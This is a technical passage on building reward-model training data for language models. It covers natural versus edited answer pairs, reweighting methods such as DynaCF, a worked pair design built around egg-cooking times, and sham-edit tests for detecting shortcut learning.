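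Pairs of a correct and an incorrect sample are hard to collect when the policy is usually right. If it is right 80% of the time, 16 samples include a wrong answer for 97% of prompts. This falls to 56% at 95% accuracy and 15% at 99%. Edits remain useful for prompts where every sample is correct.

The check can also introduce shortcuts. A program that looks for "10 to 12 minutes" will fail a right answer that says "eleven minutes", and the reward model may learn to prefer the expected wording. Right and wrong answers may also differ in length, so these pairs need the same data checks as edited ones.

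### Changing the weights instead of the pairs

A developer who can't rebuild the data can give less weight to suspicious pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this while the reward model trains. It uses simple rules to make harmless changes to each winning response, such as removing bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. It then measures how far each change moves the winner's lead over the loser, and adds a further penalty if the loser comes out ahead.

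Suppose the winner leads by 2.0 points, and two such changes reduce the lead to 1.7 and 1.5. The average shift is 0.4, so the pair gets a weight of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The minimum weight is 0.1.

On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The training overhead was 12% to 13%. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the Hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

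When they also trained on the altered winners as preferred responses, overall accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 73.1% to as low as 71.8%. This doesn't contradict Crome's results with ties, because the extra pairs compared an altered winner with the original loser. They didn't train the reward model to treat the winner and its altered version as equally good.

For the original-response shortcut, a developer could use sham edits as the harmless changes. But reweighting helps only when some pairs have less of the editing trace than others. If every pair is a corruption pair with the same trace, all pairs get similar weights, and the shortcut predicts the labels as well as before.

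In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also keep the existing pairs. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and add the reconstruction error to the reward model's loss. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

In their test, the decoder preferred a good answer to a stylistic rewrite with the same facts 87.7% of the time, but was close to chance when choosing between good and bad answers. The rewrites were wordier and more flattering, so some of that preference was justified. Even so, adding the decoder's signal to edited training pairs is risky, because it favours originals over rewrites without reliably detecting quality.

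### A training set for the egg question

Suppose the developer has 5,000 cooking prompts, a policy that is right about 80% of the time, and a reliable table of cooking times. The policy answers each prompt 16 times, and the table sorts the answers into right and wrong. Each prompt then supplies six pairs:

| Pair | Egg example | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original against corruption | "10 to 12 minutes" against a script's change to "6 minutes" | Original wins | 1 |
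| Original against correction | The policy's own "6 minutes" against a script's change to "10 to 12 minutes" | Edited version wins | 1 |
| Sham edit against corruption | A language model's rewording against the same model's version with a wrong time | Sham edit wins | 1 |
| Original against sham edit | "10 to 12 minutes" against the rewording | Tie | 1 |
| Two originals | An answer of 11 minutes against one of 6 minutes | Right answer wins | 2 |

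The script makes the same kind of edit in both directions and takes its times from the policy's own answers, so the original wins half of the script's pairs. Language-model edits are paired with originals only in ties. The best bonus for the blind reward model to give is therefore zero with either editor. Natural pairs make up a third of the 30,000 pairs. That share is a judgement, and the developer could raise it if natural errors turn out to be much subtler than planted ones.

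If the data checks find no usable trace, the developer trains the reward model and tests it on new prompts. These results would justify using it:

- In 1,600 sham pairs, the original wins between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, and a positive control wins more than 90%. The result is similar for an editor that made none of the training pairs.
- Accuracy is nearly the same on corruptions and corrections. With 91% and 89% on 400 pairs each, the origin weight is 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.34, and the quality weight is 2.20.
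- In best-of-16 on 500 prompts, the reward model clearly beats both random choice and the untrained likelihood judge. If they choose a right answer 92%, 80% and 88% of the time, the lead over the likelihood judge is about two standard errors.

A reward model that fails only the sham test can still rank the policy's own answers, since none of them has been edited. The developer shouldn't use it to compare drafts with revisions, or to train a policy whose better answers might look edited. If a reward model passes the sham test but does no better than the likelihood judge, the developer should use the likelihood judge for now and collect more of the policy's own errors.
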